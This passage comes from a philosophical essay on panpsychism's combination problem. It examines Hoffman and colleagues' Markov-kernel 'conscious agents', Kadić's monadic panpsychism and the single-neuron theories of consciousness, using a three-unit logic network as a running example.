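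If units must be entangled in a particular way to form a single subject, it is doubtful whether a network as such can be conscious. The relays in our example are not entangled in that way, so wiring them together would not make them a subject, however many there were. In a brain, the nerve cells would matter because they are connected to an entangled system, and that system would have the experiences.

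### Is the problem worse for panpsychists?

A panpsychist could also avoid combination by holding, as Leibniz did and the philosopher Nino Kadić now proposes, that a conscious subject is just one of the units. Anyone who thinks instead that a subject arises from many units has to explain how, even if the units feel nothing. In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici argues that all theories have to explain how experiences form a unity, how they get their structure, and how new ranges of qualities appear. Roelofs adds that a materialist who thinks a whole brain is conscious has to say whether each half of it is conscious too, and how the halves' experiences relate to those of the whole.

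An argument much like the one about groups of subjects applies to functionalism. We can conceive of A, B and C as unfeeling relays that follow all their rules while no subject exists, and the same seems true of a hundred billion unfeeling cells. If whatever we can conceive is possible, no organisation of unfeeling parts guarantees a subject. A functionalist can reject this argument by denying that conceivability is a good guide to possibility here. A panpsychist who has relied on conceivability to argue against functionalism can't consistently give the same reply to the argument about groups, but one who holds panpsychism for other reasons might be able to.

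In another respect functionalists have less to explain. They have to explain how parts that aren't subjects can form one, while panpsychists who think the units are subjects have to explain how many subjects can form a single one and what happens to the original subjects when they do. A panpsychist can borrow the functionalist's answer, that a system is one subject because its parts work together in the right way, but then the units' experiences contribute only to the qualities of the mind and don't explain its unity.

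Mendelovici suggests that we don't know some crucial facts about how mental things combine, and that panpsychists can appeal to this ignorance. That is reasonable, since nobody has a good account of the unity of experience. But functionalists can make the same appeal. If there are unknown facts about how a hundred experiences could become one, there may also be unknown facts about how a hundred billion cells could produce an experience.

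## Does the mathematics of "conscious agents" show how units combine?

Most proposals about how small subjects could form a large one are stated only in words, which makes it hard to check what they imply. *Objects of Consciousness* (2014), by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash, is more exact. It describes the world as a network of "conscious agents" that follow rules of probability. The agents have experiences from the start, so the combination problem applies to the theory.

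Hoffman and his colleagues acknowledge that their theory draws on Leibniz. An agent's experiences and decisions correspond to a monad's perceptions and appetitions. But agents, unlike monads, act on one another, so we can ask how their interaction affects what they experience.

### What an agent is

An agent has a set of possible experiences and a set of possible actions, and it belongs to a world with various possible states. Three tables of probabilities connect these sets. The perception table gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world. The decision table gives the probability of each action for each experience, and the action table gives the probability of each next state of the world for each action. Each table is a Markov kernel, which means that its entries are never negative and each row adds up to 1, because one of the possible outcomes must occur. The agent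 also has a counter that goes up by one with each new experience.

Hoffman and Prakash propose that the world consists entirely of agents, so whatever acts on an agent is another agent or a network of agents.

We can put unit A of the three-unit network into this form if we suppose it experiences its inputs. A has four possible experiences, one for each combination of B and C, and two possible actions, on and off. When the network is at 101, A experiences B off and C on. A is an OR gate, so it decides to be on. B and C make their own decisions, the network moves to 111, and A now experiences B and C both on. All the probabilities are 0 or 1, which the definition allows.

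The definition's only requirement for experiences is that we can assign probabilities to them. Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay (2024) explain in *Traces of Consciousness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that they wanted to assume as little as possible. Red looks more like orange than like green, for example, but they don't require a set of experiences to have any such structure, because some sets might lack it.

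They then multiply the decision, action and perception kernels together to get a single kernel that goes straight from one experience to the next. Most of the later theory uses only this kernel and the set of experiences. For instance, an agent that can experience only red and green becomes a table with two rows, which give the chances of red and green following each experience.

The simplification is exact only if the world's next state depends only on the agent's action, which isn't true of our network. In the run that starts at 010, A's readings of B and C begin 10, 01, 11, 10, 00, 01, 00. The first time A reads 01, it reads 11 next, but the second time it reads 00 next. The next reading depends on whether A itself is on, which A doesn't read. A table based on A's present reading could show how often each reading follows 01, but not which one will follow this time. Peter Lloyd, in *Berkeley's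 archetypes v Hoffman's Conscious Agents*, objects to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. He also doubts that fixed probabilities could describe an agent as complicated as a human mind.

### Putting two agents together

In 2023 Hoffman and Prakash, with Robert Prentner, applied the theory to the combination problem. They begin with agents that each have only one possible experience. One always experiences red, and the other always experiences green. Together, the two satisfy the definition of an agent, so Hoffman and his colleagues count the pair as one agent with two possible experiences.

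If the two units don't interact, red always follows red and green always follows green. If they do interact, green follows red with probability p, and red follows green with probability q. Each probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible combinations fill a square. Its four corners are the cases where nothing ever changes (p = q = 0), the two colours always swap (p = q = 1), everything becomes red (p = 0, q = 1), and everything becomes green (p = 1, q = 0).

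With n experiences, the kernel has n rows of n numbers. Each row adds up to 1, so the first n − 1 numbers determine the last, which leaves n(n − 1) numbers to choose. The possible kernels fill a shape with n(n − 1) dimensions, which Hoffman and his colleagues call the Markov polytope. (A polytope is the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions.) At each corner, every row of the kernel has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The 1 can go in any of n places in each of the n rows, so there are nⁿ corners. With three experiences, the polytope has six dimensions and 27 corners.

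The polytope catalogues every way that n experiences could follow one another if each depends only on the one before. It catalogues subjects only if satisfying the definition of an agent is enough to make a pair a subject. Any collection of agents satisfies that definition, even if they never interact. Descartes and Hobbes, the pair that Barnett thought obviously had no experience of its own, would make up an agent. The three units A, B and C would make up seven, counting each unit, each pair and all three together. Hoffman and his colleagues accept this and conclude that there is ultimately one agent, which includes all the others. But someone who doubts that pairs of people are subjects will take the result as evidence that the definition is too weak.

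It is also unclear what the combined agent experiences at any one time. To show that two agents side by side form an agent, Hoffman and his colleagues pair the two agents' experiences, so that each state of the new agent consists of one experience from each. If one agent can only see red and the other can only see green, the new agent has just one state, containing both red and green. The table with two rows instead treats red and green as alternatives, only one of which occurs at each tick.

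These are different things to explain. When you see green while smelling cabbage, you have both experiences at once, whereas a subject that sees red and then green needn't have two experiences together. Similarly, the fourth experience we were looking for in the three-unit network was an experience of 101 as a whole, not A's experience, then B's, then C's. The polytope describes sequences. The joint states are closer to what we need, but they come from listing two experiences side by side, and James said that doing this would leave each feeling where it was.

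### From two experiences to one

In combination, the original experiences survive. Like Seager, Hoffman and his colleagues also describe fusion, in which a new experience replaces them.

Suppose red is followed by red with probability 0.9 and by green with probability 0.1, and green is followed by red with probability 0.3 and by green with probability 0.7. The kernel's rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). We can find the chance of red several ticks ahead by multiplying the kernel by itself.

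| Ticks ahead | Chance of red, starting from red | Chance of red, starting from green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The starting colour matters less the further ahead we look, and both columns approach 0.75. We can also find this number directly, because in the long run the agent must leave red as often as it returns to it. If r is the share of time spent in red, then 0.1 × r = 0.3 × (1 − r), so r is 0.75 and the share spent in green is 0.25.

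In the limit, both rows of the kernel are (0.75, 0.25), so the present experience makes no difference to the next. Hoffman and his colleagues take this as the sign that the two agents have fused into one, with a single new experience that is neither red nor green. Each possible pair of long-run shares corresponds to a different new experience, so the possible fusions of red and green form a line from pure red to pure green. The fusions of three agents form a triangle, and those of n agents form a simplex, a shape with n corners and n − 1 dimensions. Some kernels never settle down. If red and green always swap, the agent alternates between them forever.

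The claim that there is now one new experience does not follow from the mathematics. A kernel whose rows are both (0.75, 0.25) still has two states. It describes a sequence in which each moment is red with probability 0.75 and green with probability 0.25, whatever the previous colour was. It does not imply that the flickering stops or that a steady third colour replaces it.

The same numbers could describe the weather. Suppose that a dry day is followed by another dry day with probability 0.9, and a wet day by another wet day with probability 0.7. Knowing today's weather then barely helps us predict the weather two weeks from now, and three-quarters of all days are dry. But each day is still either dry or wet, and the two have not fused into a new kind of weather.

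Multiplying the kernel by itself also leaves the agent unchanged and only changes how far ahead we forecast. The probabilities from one tick to the next stay the same, and red still lasts ten ticks on average. If agents fuse, another process must cause it.

A defender could reply that the fused agent lives at a slower pace, so that many ticks of the original agents are a single moment for it, just as we see one blended colour when a two-coloured disc spins fast enough. This is probably the best way to make sense of the proposal, but the disc looks blended to someone who is already a subject and whose eyes can't keep up. The analogy doesn't show how two subjects could produce a third who sees the blend.

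The long-run shares also leave out how long each colour lasts at a time. A kernel with rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.03, 0.97) also spends three-quarters of its time in red, but each stretch of red or green lasts ten times as long. Both kernels would fuse into the same experience, and the theory doesn't explain why the shares should matter but the length of the stretches should not. It also doesn't specify what the experience with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 is like. The simplex has enough points for every colour and smell we know, but, as with entangled states, that doesn't tell us how any of them feels. We would need something like James's "curious physical law" for that.

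Lloyd makes a similar complaint. He thinks fusion would be plausible if agents were only descriptions of what something does, but they are supposed to be actual experiences, and he asks what it would be like to undergo fusion. He also points out that when a dentist numbs your jaw, everything else you see, hear and feel stays the same. He concludes that a mind's experiences are all the experiences of the smaller units it came from, not new ones that replaced them. This counts against the idea that your present experience is a thorough fusion, but it counts less against combination, where the original experiences survive. Since the theory allows both, it needs an account of which occurs in a person, and when.

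### Watching part of a chain

*Traces of Consciousness* instead starts with a large agent and finds smaller ones inside it. Suppose an agent has three possible experiences, 1, 2 and 3, and its kernel is as follows.

| Now | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If we watch the agent but ignore experience 3, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 looks like 1, 1, 2. To find the kernel for what we see, we add the probability of each direct step to the probability of making the same step with a detour through 3. From 1, the agent goes straight to 1 with probability 0.5. It goes to 3 with probability 0.2, and half of those times it returns to 1, which adds 0.1. So after 1 we next see 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. After 2, the same reasoning gives 0.3 for 1 and 0.7 for 2. The new kernel, with rows (0.6,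 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), is called the trace of the original on states 1 and 2. If 3 could follow itself, we would have to add detours of every length.

In the long run, the full agent spends 5/14 of its time in state 1, 10/21 in state 2 and 1/6 in state 3. If we drop state 3 and rescale the other two shares to sum to 1, we get 3/7 and 4/7, which are the long-run shares of the trace. *Traces of Consciousness* proves that this holds whenever every state can eventually be reached from every other.

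Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay define one agent as observing another if its kernel is a trace of the other's kernel. An observer is therefore always part of what it observes. This is a surprising use of "observe", since we normally think we can observe a tree without being part of it. But they see it as an advantage because it removes the idea of an observer who stands outside the world.

The trace relation between kernels is a partial order. Every kernel is a trace of itself, a trace of a trace is also a trace, and two different kernels can't be traces of each other. The order describes how a large agent divides, because each choice of its states gives a smaller agent. It also describes how small agents might combine, because two agents belong together if both are traces of some larger one. The authors call this a "powerful theory" for the combination problem.

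It is harder to work out a large agent from its parts than to work out the parts from the large agent. Imagine one agent that always cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and another that always cycles through 3, 2, 1. If we watch only states 1 and 2, both agents alternate between them, and the same is true of the other two pairs. So three small agents, one for each pair of states, could be parts of either large agent, and we can't tell which from the small agents alone. *Traces of Consciousness* recognises that many pairs of kernels have no single smallest kernel containing both, and says that one can exist only if the two share at least two states and agree about them. This answers precisely when two processes fit together. But if a large agent's experiences depend on the order in which they occur, the small agents don't always determine those experiences.

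The larger difficulty is whether a trace is a separate subject. The paper introduces the idea with someone watching a pattern of red, green and blue who decides to attend only to the red and green. This example has just one subject, who is ignoring the blue. Yet the same trace is supposed to describe a second, smaller subject that never experiences blue. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so it can't explain what makes them different. Cosmopsychists face the same problem.

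Traces also omit whole states, whereas a person who loses one kind of experience usually keeps the others at the same moment. If each of your states includes everything you see, hear and feel at that time, numbing your jaw removes something from nearly all of them. To describe this, we would have to group states that differ only in how your jaw feels. The paper mentions this kind of grouping, which it calls coarse-graining, as possible future work.

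### What networks of agents can represent

In *Conscious agent networks*, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) ask what connected agents can do. They start with a simple agent whose experience and action are one bit each. If the rules involve no chance and can be run backwards, its experience can affect its action in four ways, and its action can affect its next experience in four ways. Depending on the rules, the agent may stay in one state or repeat a cycle of up to four states.

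The agent has only two possible experiences, whichever rules it follows, and it can't observe the rules. Fields and colleagues insist on this point, but it is hard to reconcile with the later account of fusion, in which two kernels with the same starting experiences can yield different new ones because their long-run shares differ. The two views are compatible if fusion creates a new agent with its own set of experiences, but then something has to determine which experiences the old agents' rules give the new agent.

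An agent needs memory to learn. Fields and colleagues imagine one that experiences only "hungry" and "not hungry", and eats whenever it is hungry. It has no experience of eating, so it can't learn that eating relieves hunger. They add memory by attaching a second, smaller agent that copies each experience and feeds it back on the next tick. The enlarged agent experiences both what is happening now and what happened just before.

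The same addition, one step of memory, would give unit A enough information to work out the state of the whole network and what it will read next, which its present reading alone did not. Since A is an OR gate, it can work out from its previous reading whether it is on now. If it remembers that B was on and C was off, and it now reads B off and C on, the network must be at 101. But this information would belong to A's own experience. One unit can represent the whole network without a fourth subject appearing, and representing the whole isn't the same as having B's and C's experiences.

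An agent with a longer memory counts how often each action followed each experience, and how often each experience followed each action. It can use these counts to predict what an action will lead to, and if it also records which experiences are good or bad, it can choose actions on that basis. Fields and colleagues also claim to build attention, categorisation and planning from the same parts.

They argue that networks of agents can compute anything a computer can. They also say that the ordinary AND operation is not a Markov kernel, and they use a reversible substitute instead. This seems to be a slip, since a kernel can send two different states to the same successor, as unit B does, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If networks of agents can compute anything a computer can, then they can also represent memory and planning. That is not evidence that minds are made of agents, because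 a network of unfeeling logic gates could represent the same things.

Fields and colleagues say their framework covers the formal properties of conscious processes, such as how recall works, and is not meant to be a theory of awareness or to explain how anything feels. They also say that experiences need not combine by being listed side by side. If you combine a shapeless experience of red with a colourless experience of a circle, you get a red circle only if the redness is confined within the boundary. The original, diffuse redness is then lost, so the red circle is something new. This describes human experience better than a list does, but a kernel that loses information when it combines two inputs could equally describe a printer colouring in a circle.

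### What makes the mathematics about experience?

Markov kernels are widely used in probability, and the same table can describe colours in a mind, weather in a town or the length of a queue in a shop. If a shopkeeper records the length of the queue only when one or two people are waiting, her record follows a trace. The theorems about traces and long-run shares are therefore true of queues too, and would be true even if nothing had any experience. They are about consciousness only if we assume that the states are experiences.

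Percy's main criticism in *Reflections on Fusions of Consciousness* (2024), a sympathetic review of the 2023 work, is that a mathematical model describes how something behaves but not what it is. He asks what happens to two agents when Hoffman and his colleagues multiply their sets of experiences together. They might answer that we can know only the mathematical form of what happens. Percy thinks this would be reasonable, but then the mathematics can't be evidence that the agents really combine. He also finds an unstated assumption that if one mathematical structure matches another, the things described by the first could ground the things described by the second. We would need a separate reason to believe this, since matching structures are common and most matches involve no grounding.

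*Traces of Consciousness* admits that its theory assumes experience. It compares what makes experience possible to a "miracle" that the theory describes but doesn't explain, and calls the theory one "from" consciousness, not of it. It points out that every scientific theory has assumptions that the theory can't explain. It also argues that no physicalist theory has ever explained a specific experience, such as the taste of chocolate, and cites Leibniz's mill as the reason that none ever will.

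This answers the complaint that the theory doesn't explain why there is any experience at all, but not the complaint about combination. A theorist may assume that the smallest agents have experiences, but the theory was supposed to show whether a group of them has an experience of its own. If the definition of an agent already makes every group an agent, the theorist has assumed that answer too. The charge against physicalists also applies to the theory, because relabelling the states of an agent that sees red and green as "chocolate" and "vanilla" would change nothing in its kernel. Percy suggests that a useful next step would be to say which agents have which experiences.

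Lloyd asks the more basic questions of how agents communicate, given that they are not in space and have no medium between them, and what stops one agent from leaking into another. He agrees with Hoffman that only minds exist, so his objection doesn't rest on materialism. *Traces of Consciousness* treats the influence of one agent on another as a further assumption, with no mechanism beneath it. That is consistent, since any explanation has to stop somewhere. But the question of what holds an agent together is hard to set aside, because without an answer we can draw the boundaries of agents wherever we like. Fields and colleagues say that a theorist can draw a line around any connected group in their networks and treat it as one agent, but a person's boundaries are presumably not up to a theorist.

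Hoffman and his colleagues also hope to derive physics from the theory. Hoffman and Prakash cite simulations of evolution in which creatures that see only what matters for survival drive out creatures that see the world accurately. They conclude that objects in space are like icons on a computer screen, useful but nothing like what lies behind them. *Traces of Consciousness* proposes that a particle is how a certain group of an agent's states appears to us, and that its mass reflects how unpredictable the changes between those states are. The authors plan to test this against measurements of the inside of the proton. Percy replies that agents can compute anything, so it is unsurprising that they can reproduce the mathematics of physics, and that the account of combination doesn't depend on whether space is fundamental. A successful test would be remarkable, but it would test only the kernels.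 The authors ask whether success might show only that they had found a deeper physical theory, and they answer that their theory is about consciousness because it starts from consciousness.

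## Could the conscious subject be just one of the units?

A panpsychist who gives up the idea that subjects combine can still think the network matters to experience, because the other units might shape what a single unit experiences without merging with it. Leibniz's dominant monad was a single conscious unit, but no other monad could affect it. Modern versions let the units interact, so a whole brain can supply the content of an experience that only one small part of it has.

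### A point of view that the other units fill

Kadić (2024), in *Monadic panpsychism*, accepts Coleman's argument that subjects cannot combine and asks what a panpsychist can say instead. His units are the basic particles of physics, whatever those turn out to be. Each has a point of view and little else by itself, and the rest of its experience depends on its relations to the other units in the same causal structure. A quark on its own might have only a rudimentary quark-type experience, but in a working brain it could also experience everything you are now seeing, hearing and thinking.

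Kadić points out that other philosophers have treated the qualities of experience as relational. On one such view, an experience of orange is what it is because of how similar it is to other colour experiences, being closer to red than to green. This precedent supports Kadić less than it might seem to, because it concerns similarities between experiences, while his relations are causal ones between particles.

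Kadić describes three versions of the theory. In the static version, one unit is permanently dominant, so it alone has the full human experience. The young Leibniz held a similar view, placing the soul in an indestructible point at the centre of the brain. Kadić rejects the static version because the whole organism would perish if that unit left the brain. He thinks it unnecessary and empirically suspect to suppose that so much depends on a single particle.

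In the dynamic version, only one unit, the dominant one, has the full experience at any moment, but which unit is dominant can change. If the dominant unit leaves the brain, another takes over. In the global version, every unit in the relevant part of the brain has the full experience at the same time. Kadić defends both versions, though he finds the global one less appealing.

He also has to answer the problems about qualities and structure. He says a unit may have few properties of its own but can stand in any number of relations, so a few basic qualities could give rise to as many experienced qualities as there are causal structures. On his view, since the structure fixes the experience, identical brain states always come with identical experiences, and the extra qualities don't disturb the laws of physics.

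This gives Kadić enough qualities, but it doesn't explain why a causal relation should feel like anything in particular. Coleman starts with qualities that nobody experiences and needs organisation to supply the awareness, while Kadić starts with bare points of view and needs organisation to supply the qualities. Chalmers's objection to Coleman applies here too, because we can conceive of a bare point of view that stands in all the right relations without any experience of redness.

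The problem about structure is that a patch of red looks smooth, while the brain activity behind it consists of many separate events. Kadić replies that the subject is simple, so we should expect its experience to be smooth. This reply doesn't explain why a chessboard looks divided into squares. To explain that, he can use Goff's suggestion that the brain has structure at many levels and that our experience matches one of the less basic levels. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, who argues that an experience of something smooth need not itself be smooth, just as an experience of something red need not be red.

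### Are subjects indivisible?

In *Leibniz provides the blueprint for panpsychism*, Siddharth also proposes a return to indivisible centres of experience, which neither fuse nor split. Siddharth argues for this in *Are composite subjects possible?* (2024), in an argument we paraphrase below.

1. Human subjects seem to be true unities, whose experiences no other subject can share.
2. We know subjects directly only from our own case, so we should trust how they seem unless we can form a clear conception of a subject that is different.
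3. We have no such conception.
4. So all subjects are unified and private.
5. A composite subject would get its subjectivity and its experiences from smaller subjects.
6. So composite subjects are impossible.

Siddharth distinguishes the question of what a composite subject would be from the question of which relation would produce one. He thinks Goff's phenomenal bonding answers only the second question, which matters only if composite subjects are possible.

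In *A Reply to S Siddharth's 'Against Phenomenal Bonding'*, Miller (2022) objected that an earlier paper by Siddharth gave no reason to believe that subjects are unified and private. Siddharth answers with the second premise, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that they are. But he admits that he can't rigorously defend the two intuitions and that his opponents could accuse him of begging the question.

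The intuition about privacy seems weaker than the one about unity. You never feel your neighbour's toothache, which is some evidence that separate people don't share experiences. But if a part of your brain shared your experiences, as Roelofs thinks possible, those experiences would seem the same to you as they do now. The intuition about unity is harder to dismiss, although it may reflect only how we think of subjects, as with Barnett's pair of people.

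If subjects really are indivisible, a whole brain can't be one, and we have to look for the subject among its parts.

### Conscious cells

James discussed a biological version of this idea in *The Principles of Psychology*. In this version, every brain cell has its own consciousness, and yours belongs to one "pontifical" cell that all the others influence. Their states combine only in the sense that they jointly affect this cell. James saw two difficulties. No cell in the brain stands out as the centre of the whole system. Also, cells consist of molecules, and molecules of atoms, so someone looking for a true unit has no reason to stop at the cell. He thought that continuing to the atom would take us back to Leibniz's monads, and beyond anything we could verify.

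In *Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?* (2005), Jonathan Edwards avoids the first difficulty by supposing that many cells are conscious. He starts from the fact that we experience colour, shape, sound and touch together. He argues that the signals passing between neurons are separate and can come together only inside a cell, so an experience that unites them must belong to a single cell. Since it is unlikely that only one neuron is conscious, he suggests that every neuron has its own version of our consciousness.

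Sevush (2005) independently reached a similar proposal in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*. He thinks the content of a neuron's experience corresponds to a pattern of electrical activity in its dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. Most neurons would have only simple experiences. What looks like a single mind behind our behaviour would be "a chorus of minds".

Edwards and Somov (2023), in *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*, illustrate the argument with coloured shapes. A brain has to bring the right signals together to respond to a red square and a blue triangle but not to a blue square and a red triangle. They say this happens only in the dendrites of individual neurons. The rest of the brain's wiring carries signals from one cell to the next, which is a sequence of separate events rather than a single event.

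Edwards and Somov also argue that one cell could receive enough information for a human experience. The neurobiologist Horace Barlow estimated that an experience draws on about 1,000 signals, and some neurons have as many as 50,000 inputs. But a cell whose thousands of inputs all concerned one corner of the visual field couldn't experience the whole scene. Edwards and Somov accept that many cells may get only a limited version, and they guess that thousands or millions get the full one.

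The weakest step is the assumption that signals can belong to one experience only if they act together on one receiver. A group of neurons can respond to a red square, with each neuron contributing part of the response. Edwards and Somov would point out that nothing in the group receives the whole pattern, but a functionalist thinks the group can still be the subject. To rule this out, we would need an argument like Siddharth's that subjects are indivisible.

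In answer to James's second difficulty, Edwards (2023) proposes in *Modern Monads* that the subject is a mode of vibration extending through the cell's dendrites, rather than the cell as a lump of matter. A violin string's vibration similarly belongs to the whole string, and physicists can treat it as one unit with its own share of energy. On Edwards's theory, the vibration in the dendrites would be the listener rather than the sound heard.

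He chooses a vibration partly to explain how a simple thing could have one perception after another. A photon can't have a series of perceptions, because it delivers its energy once and is gone. A mode of vibration can last for years, gaining and losing energy in response to what happens around it. But we can also describe a vibrating string as many atoms moving together. We have a reason to treat the vibration as one unit when we calculate its energy, but that isn't obviously a reason to think it has a single point of view.

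The theory requires a mode that extends through the dendrites, responds to the pattern of incoming signals, and affects whether the cell fires. Scientists could investigate whether such a mode exists. Edwards and Somov cite work suggesting that it may, but call this speculation. Their evidence is mainly about how neurons are connected, and Sevush likewise argues that some neurons receive input complex and varied enough for a full experience. This supports the claim that a neuron could have our experiences, but we would also expect single cells to receive complex input if the whole brain were the subject.

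Edwards suggests that experimenters might be able to settle whether a conscious perception lasts about 20 milliseconds, in step with the cycle of neural firing, or closer to a second. We would learn something about perception from either answer, but we still would not know whether the perceiver was a cell or a brain.

### Can a unit with one bit experience three?

When the three-unit network is at 101, A is on and reads that B is off and C is on. These facts together describe the whole state, but A has only two states of its own. Its reading makes it stay on at the next tick, as would reading B on and C off, or both on. Nothing that A keeps distinguishes these three readings, which is a reason to doubt that A can experience the whole state.

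If a unit can experience only what it holds, A has at most two possible experiences, which is too few for a network with eight states. Leibniz's monads don't have this problem, because each carries its own representation of the whole universe.

Edwards can say that although a neuron either fires or doesn't, the voltages along its dendrites can form a vast number of patterns. If A were a neuron, it could have one input site for B and another for C, and a vibration that responded to both. It could then experience B off and C on, even though its output was a single bit. It still wouldn't experience its own state, since it receives no signal about that state. Edwards and Somov accept this, saying that brain cells know nothing about themselves as brain cells. In a network of three units, this leaves out a third of the state, but in a brain it would leave out almost none of it.

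Kadić can give a different answer, because on his theory A's experience depends on its relations as well as on what is inside it. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby, even if nothing inside him changes. Similarly, A can have the property of being on while B is off and C is on, although A stores only one bit. So it isn't contradictory to say that a unit that stores one bit has an experience of three bits.

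If A's relations fix what it experiences, its experience changes three times as the network passes through 101, 111, 110 and 100, even though A stays on the whole time. This is strange, because a man who becomes an uncle in his sleep doesn't feel the change, and it is hard to see how A could feel a change that consists only in B or C turning on or off. Kadić could insist that experience is an exception, a relational property that its owner feels, but that would repeat the claim we were trying to understand without explaining it.

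A also can't act on everything it supposedly experiences. Its next state is the same after 101 as after 111, whereas C stays on after 101 and turns off after 111. So if the network could report what A experienced, the report would have to come from the network and not from A alone.

Edwards and Somov think that many cells together produce a person's reports of her experience. They imagine 160,000 marines standing in formation when their commander asks who the president is. Each has learned whether to raise a white banner in response to that question, and together they display the president's face to a plane overhead. In the same way, a conscious cell would contribute only a tiny part of what a person says about her experience. Her words would match the cell's experience because both depended on the same signals.

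### What makes one unit dominant?

The case for A experiencing the whole network applies equally to B and C. In state 101, B is off while A and C are on, and C is on while A is on and B is off, so each unit's relations to the other two include the whole state. The dynamic version therefore needs something to make one unit dominant.

Kadić assumes that the structure of experience mirrors the brain's causal structure, so finding out how the brain integrates information should give us a clue to which unit is dominant. He mentions the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons that Crick and Koch thought might integrate this information. But even if they were right, there would still be an enormous number of particles in the claustrum to choose from, and he concedes that nobody could tell from outside which one was dominant without major scientific advances. Only the dominant unit could know that it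 was dominant. The person's saying so wouldn't help an observer, because the brain would produce the same words whichever unit was dominant.

So we couldn't determine whether the dynamic or the global version was true by observing behaviour or ordinary brain activity. The static version implies that losing one specific particle would be fatal, but we couldn't test this without knowing which particle to remove.

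Kadić thinks that an explanation of dominance is still possible in principle, and a fact doesn't have to be observable to be real. It is harder to say what would make a unit dominant. We can see the difficulty by trying a rule of our own on the three-unit network. Under this rule, the dominant unit is the one whose state rules out the most of the eight possible states the network could have been in a moment before.

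| State now | Left open by A | Left open by B | Left open by C | Dominant unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6 | 6 | 4 | C |
| 111 | 6 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 110 | 6 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 4 | C |
| 001 | 2 | 6 | 4 | A |

The rule always selects one unit here, but it doesn't explain why being selected should matter so much. At 100, C leaves four earlier states open, while A and B each leave six. It would be odd if this modest difference gave C the whole experience and left A and B with almost none. In a brain, where neighbouring particles have nearly the same relations to everything else, the differences could be far smaller.

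Siddharth and Tejas Bhojraj avoid this sharp cut-off. According to Closer to Truth's *Kadić's Monadic Panpsychism*, a summary that Kadić verified in January 2026, they think that a group of neighbouring units have similarly rich experiences, and that there is no fact about exactly which one is dominant. The unit that thinks of itself as you might not even have the richest experience in your head. This is more plausible than a single dominant unit, but it gives up on finding just one conscious subject in each person.

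### When the role passes to another unit

Under the rule in the table, C is dominant at 100 and A is dominant at 001. Once the network starts alternating between these states, the dominant unit changes at every tick. If a subject is a unit, the network's experiences alternate between two subjects, A and C.

The same would be true of a person on the dynamic version. If the role passed to another particle overnight, the subject who woke up would not be the one who fell asleep. She would have the same memories, because these depend on the brain's structure, and would feel that she had been there all along. Nobody would notice the change, because the experience would carry on, whereas in Chalmers's dancing qualia the subject fails to notice a change in the experience itself.

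On the dynamic version, someone who dreads tomorrow's dental appointment might not be the one who feels the drill, even though she will be alive and her brain will be working normally. The static version would avoid this result, but Kadić has already rejected it.

The best reply is that a person and a subject are different things. Edwards and Somov describe a person as a story that a colony of cells tells itself over many years. The colony continues even though its members contribute differently at different times, just as the Italians remain the Italians. Edwards (2024), in *A 21st Century MONADOLOGY or Principles of Philosophy*, goes further and replaces Leibniz's immortal soul with an audience of short-lived "listeners". If what we care about in survival is the continuing story, a change of listener may not matter.

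This reply is consistent, but it loses much of the single-unit view's appeal. Leibniz wanted a simple substance that remained the same self through all its perceptions. If the self is a story that many units share, the simplicity of a subject explains only the self's unity at a moment, and its unity over time comes from how the units are organised.

### Billions of subjects in one head

The global version doesn't need a handover, because every unit in the relevant structure has the full experience, and if one fails, the rest carry on. But your head would then contain billions of subjects, each thinking it is you.

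Kadić replies that you wouldn't notice the other conscious units. He compares the units to a billion identical pianos playing the same melody in perfect time, which would sound like one piano. Edwards and Somov similarly argue that each conscious cell would take itself to be the only one, because no subject is directly aware of another's experience and the brain has no signal that means "another me over there".

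These replies explain why you would seem to be alone, which answers the objection that introspection rules out many subjects. But they don't reduce the number of subjects. If each subject feels the pain when you have a headache, there are billions of headaches. Edwards and Somov ask whether each subject would have its own right to relief. They answer that rights belong to the whole colony, and they leave readers to decide what follows for the cells. Someone who thinks pain matters because of how it feels to a subject will find that answer hard to accept.

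The global version also seems to conflict with Kadić's principle. If a unit's place in the structure fixes its experience, units in different places should have different experiences. In the three-unit network, A reads B and C, while B reads A and C, so it isn't clear why they should experience the same thing. Kadić suggests that the contents of the brain might spread through all its units until each reflects the whole. But then most of the differences between the units' positions would have no effect on their experience, and we would need a reason for that. Siddharth and Bhojraj's neighbourhood fits the principle better, because its members have similar positions and similar experiences, which don't have to be identical.

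## What would make several units one subject?

If a subject isn't a single unit, it must be a set of units, and even a small network contains several. A, B and C form three pairs and one trio. A hundred units form more than 10³⁰ sets. Your brain minus one neuron is also a set, almost identical to your whole brain. The boundary problem is to say which of these sets is the subject, and why.

Functionalists face this problem as much as panpsychists do, because a brain without one neuron is organised almost exactly like the whole brain. A good answer would be based on something in the units themselves that explains why one set has an experience and overlapping sets don't.

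### Causes, effects and cuts

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives the most exact answer so far. It starts from features that its defenders think every experience has, including unity and definiteness. Unity means that when you see the word SONO, you have one experience of the whole word, not one of SO and another of NO. Definiteness means that an experience includes some things and leaves others out. The theory then describes, in terms of causes and effects, what a physical system would have to be like to have the same features.

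Oizumi and colleagues illustrate the 2014 version's calculation with the three-unit network in state 100, where only A is on. The first step is to find what each unit's state implies about the rest of the set one tick earlier and one tick later. C is an XOR gate and is off, so A and B must have been both off or both on one tick earlier. B is an AND gate that takes input from C, so it will be off one tick later. If we know only that C is off, the probability that A will then be on is 1/2. If we knew nothing about the current state, the probability of being on would be 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

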